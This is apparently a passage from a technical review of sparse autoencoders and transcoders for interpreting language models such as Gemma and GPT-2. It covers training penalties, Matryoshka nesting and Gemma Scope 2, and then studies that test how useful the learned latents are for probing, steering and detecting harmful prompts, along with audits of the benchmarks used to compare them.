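L* is the target number of active latents. With the original penalty, researchers have to try several values of λ to get the L0 they want. The new penalty is zero at the target and rises on both sides of it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested a similar penalty in the JumpReLU paper, and the resulting SAEs came close to their targets with about the same fidelity as SAEs trained with the original penalty.

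**Frequency penalty.** A second penalty discourages high-frequency latents. In a March 2025 team update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why the L0 penalty doesn't prevent them. The average L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1%. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, using the same STE method. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this largely removed the high-frequency latents. Reconstruction became slightly worse but still compared favourably with Gated and TopK SAEs, which is evidence that JumpReLU's lead doesn't depend on these latents. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

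It is less clear whether researchers should want this. Smith and colleagues warned that the penalty might only split one uninterpretable latent into several that fire less often, or remove meaningful directions. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives some support to the second concern. Most high-frequency latents have a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires at the same time. Since a latent's value can't be negative, such a pair could represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative. The individual latents change with the training seed, but the space they span stays much the same, so they seem to reflect something real in the model.

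Matryoshka training addresses feature absorption, a problem that an exact L0 penalty can't fix because it comes from counting active latents. Suppose one latent represents female names and another represents the name Lily. If both fire on "Lily", the penalty is 2λ. If the Lily latent's direction also includes the general female-name direction, it can represent both features alone, with a penalty of only λ. The general latent then learns to fire on female names except Lily.

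Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries inside a single SAE. In their main experiment, the SAE reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions. A general latent in the smallest dictionary therefore has to activate on "Lily" even if a later latent specialises in it, because the smallest reconstruction doesn't include the later latent.

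They tested absorption on Gemma 2 2B by checking whether latents for a token's first letter failed to fire where they should. At an L0 of 40, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch. It explained slightly less variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

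Google DeepMind's release post *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presented Matryoshka training as a solution to certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. McDougall and colleagues were more cautious, and listed as an open question whether this training helps resolve feature splitting.

**Transcoders.** A transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for an MLP. Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to trace how an MLP computes its output from its input, which an SAE trained on the output can't show. Tracing this through the MLP itself is hard because the signal passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between latents in different transcoders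 are linear, which makes it much easier to work out how one latent affects another. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

Most of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 come in two versions, one of which adds a direct linear path from input to output. The latents then don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP's computation, and reconstruction improves. For the two smallest models, the team also trained cross-layer transcoders, which cover all the MLP layers together. These needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influences on a prediction.

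The two releases differ as follows:

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All five sizes of Gemma 3 |
| SAEs for chat models | Three layers of the 9B model | Every layer of every size |
| Sparsity penalty | λ·L0 | Quadratic around a target L0, plus a frequency penalty |
| Reconstruction loss | Whole dictionary | Nested dictionaries |
| Transcoders | Gemma 2 2B only | Every layer of every size |
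| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |

The chat SAEs started from the weights of the base-model SAEs and continued training on Gemma's own replies to user prompts. Across the whole release, the team trained more than a trillion parameters. Google DeepMind hoped that researchers would use the tools to audit AI agents and to develop defences against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. In its forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team expressed a more modest hope that others would find the tools useful, but it had already made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

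## Tests of whether the learned latents are useful

An SAE can have good fidelity and a low L0 without finding the concepts that a language model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check the SAE against, so both scores are only proxies. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and an L0 of 1. It could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but this would tell researchers nothing about the model.

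Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing SAEs with dictionaries built from labelled data and by checking whether SAEs beat simpler methods at practical tasks.

### A reference dictionary for one task

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda chose a task narrow enough that they could build a good dictionary themselves. They did the project through MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, with Nanda as adviser. The paper came out in May 2024, between the Gated SAE and JumpReLU papers.

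The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that the language model GPT-2 Small uses for this task. Some detect the repeated name and its position, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each prompt by three attributes: the answer name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

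They computed one direction for each value of each attribute. For the answer "Mary", the direction is

u(Mary) = average activation over prompts with the answer Mary − average over all prompts

Adding a prompt's three directions to the overall average gives the reconstruction. This supervised feature dictionary also makes editing simple. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtract one direction and add another:

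edited activation = activation − u(Mary) + u(Anna)

As an invented example, suppose an activation has only two entries. The overall average is (1, 1), the average for Mary is (3, 1) and the average for Anna is (1, 4). Subtracting the overall average gives the directions (2, 0) for Mary and (0, 3) for Anna. The edit subtracts Mary's direction and adds Anna's, which turns an activation of (3.2, 0.9) into (1.2, 3.9). To check such an edit, the researchers ran GPT-2 on the same sentence with Anna in place of Mary and inserted the real activations from that run into the original run. A good edit leads to the same prediction as inserting the real activations.

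They used the supervised dictionary as a reference for SAEs in three tests:

- **Sufficiency and necessity.** The researchers replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured whether GPT-2 still preferred the right name. They also removed the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the reconstruction error, to see whether the preference disappeared.
- **Sparse control.** A search algorithm edited each activation by removing a few of its latents or adding a few from the altered prompt. It ignored what the latents meant, so an SAE with unfamiliar concepts could still pass.
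- **Interpretability.** The researchers looked for latents that fired on prompts with a particular attribute value, or a simple combination of values, and on few others. They then kept or deleted these latents to see whether GPT-2 relied on them.

### Results on the name task

Supervised edits agreed with the true intervention more than 80% of the time, even though each edit only swapped one direction for another. This figure is less informative for edits to the repeated name, because leaving the activation unedited often gave mostly the same predictions as the true intervention.

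SAEs trained on the task's own prompts did worse. With two to six changes, they could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes to have a statistically significant effect, and some of those edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. These general-text SAEs controlled the model about as poorly as task SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained with decoder directions frozen at random values.

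The general-text SAEs contained many latents that matched names and positions. An SAE can therefore have readable latents for a task but offer little control over it.

The task SAEs also had two faults. The first was feature occlusion, in which an SAE learns the stronger of two concepts in the same activation and misses the weaker one. One attention head used both the answer name and the repeated name, and both affected the output, but the SAEs found many latents for answer names and few for repeated names. The supervised directions for answer names were slightly longer. When the researchers artificially weakened them, the SAEs found more latents for repeated names, which supports the idea that the difference in length was a cause.

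The SAEs also over-split features. They often used ten or more latents for the order of the names, which has only two possible values, and each latent covered a small group of prompts with no clear meaning. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many randomly chosen latents could have a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster. This was true for any strength of L1 penalty and even with unlimited data, so more training data would not necessarily solve the problem.

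The study covers one task and one small model. People chose the attributes, and an SAE might divide the activations in a different but equally valid way, although the sparse control test partly allows for this. The SAEs were also standard L1 models with little tuning, so the results don't show whether a Gated or JumpReLU SAE would have done better.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested JumpReLU SAEs on a more practical task, linear probing. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. If SAE latents match real concepts, a probe using only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, especially when the data are poor.

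The team collected 113 binary classification datasets and ran Gemma 2 9B on them, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those latents. They compared these probes with methods that used the model's activations directly, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

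The team chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, because picking the best SAE probe after seeing the test results would have favoured SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with deliberately wrong labels, SAE probes showed no advantage over logistic regression.

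SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

Stronger baselines also weakened an earlier positive result from Anthropic, which had combined latent values from every token in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets against baselines that used only the last token. That figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines also combined tokens, using a learned attention mechanism.

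The team then tested whether newer SAE designs were better for probing, comparing eight types on Gemma 2 2B, including Gated and JumpReLU. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant, so the 2024 improvements in fidelity had not clearly improved probing.

### Detecting harmful intent

The DeepMind team ran its own test on a safety problem, detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, where a probe trained on whole activations might rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

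They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The unfamiliar set used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE latents couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents did fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

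Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. On familiar test prompts, a linear probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction scored only 0.002 below a probe on the original activation, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 below. The team couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap came from bad latents. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help.

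SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. A latent that seemed to detect question marks was among the best at separating the classes, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this clue and others before the final comparison, and removing them also helped the linear probe. But SAEs may not be necessary for such work. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, then found that logistic regression could identify them too.

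### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

In March 2025 the team announced that it would give basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said their probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. They also cited negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, known flaws such as feature absorption, and the shortage of tasks on which SAEs clearly beat other methods. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but still recommended them for exploring unexplained model behaviour. They wanted future work to focus on the flaws of SAEs instead of further gains in fidelity at a given L0.

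Sam Marks objected to the weight the team gave to probing. He argued that sparse probes might not generalise better than ordinary ones even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap still counted against SAEs. Marks also argued that when an ordinary method beats an SAE, researchers should lower their estimate of how much interpretability as a whole is needed, not only their opinion of SAEs. He counted a linear probe as an ordinary method if researchers use it only to classify.

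The experiments show only that SAEs were unnecessary for these tasks, all of which came with labelled examples. Marks thought SAEs were more promising where nobody has labels that isolate the unwanted concept. He and his colleagues had used SAE latents, without any gender labels, to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. He conceded that deleting certain words also worked well there, which made the example less impressive.

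### Comparing designs with SAEBench

Single tasks can be unrepresentative, so Karvonen and colleagues combined eight measures in one benchmark:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict when a latent fires from a written description |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a labelled concept |
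| Feature absorption | Whether general latents fail to fire where more specific ones do |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, but not others |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but spares other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting latents stops a classifier from using an irrelevant clue |
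| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier |

They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 below 100, JumpReLU SAEs had better fidelity than Gated SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. The differences between designs mostly disappeared at higher L0. In DeepMind's own tests on the 9B model, by contrast, JumpReLU SAEs had matched or slightly beaten TopK SAEs.

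Fidelity didn't reliably predict the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs had worse fidelity than Gated ones but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity. All the newer designs beat standard ReLU SAEs on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, which is some evidence that the 2024 work improved more than just reconstruction. But the best single-latent probing scores came from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200.

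### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

Two of those four measures, SCR and TPP, did badly in Chanin's (2026) audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. With large sets of deleted latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained. Chanin also constructed a perfect SAE for synthetic activations whose true features were known. At the standard setting, this SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

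A version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit, but even it separated similar SAEs poorly. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on several measures a different variant scored best each time. Small differences in benchmark scores between closely related designs may therefore be noise.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared normal SAEs with SAEs that had partly random weights. In the most successful baseline, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL.

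These directions were not entirely random, though. A unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, and the encoder was free to learn. SAEs with completely frozen decoders did worse on some tests, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL at moderate and high L0, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. They could still match normal SAEs on sparse probing, perhaps because a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match a concept by chance.

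Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU and the other two recovered only 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. They suggested that TopK's fixed limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, because the synthetic features occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text. Still, the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions.

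### Readable latents are not always useful

Smith and colleagues pointed out that the usual average of interpretability scores gives a latent that fires constantly the same weight as one that almost never fires. When they weighted each latent by how often it fired, Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0, ahead of JumpReLU and TopK.

A latent can also have a clear meaning but fail to fire on many texts that fit it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a latent, then checked whether the latent fired on them. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 82 of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores fired on no more than half of the new texts. Human raters judged 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did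 activate the latent. It is uncertain how common such failures are across the whole SAE, because the method excluded 79% of its latents, including rare ones. On average, latents in wider SAEs fired on a smaller share of the new texts.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. They trained 90 SAEs of five designs, including Gated and JumpReLU, on three language models. A language model judged whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

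The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.42 among JumpReLU SAEs and −0.20 among Gated SAEs, although the Gated figure was not significantly different from zero.

Many latents have little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues then selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by 53% on average over the best previous selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.
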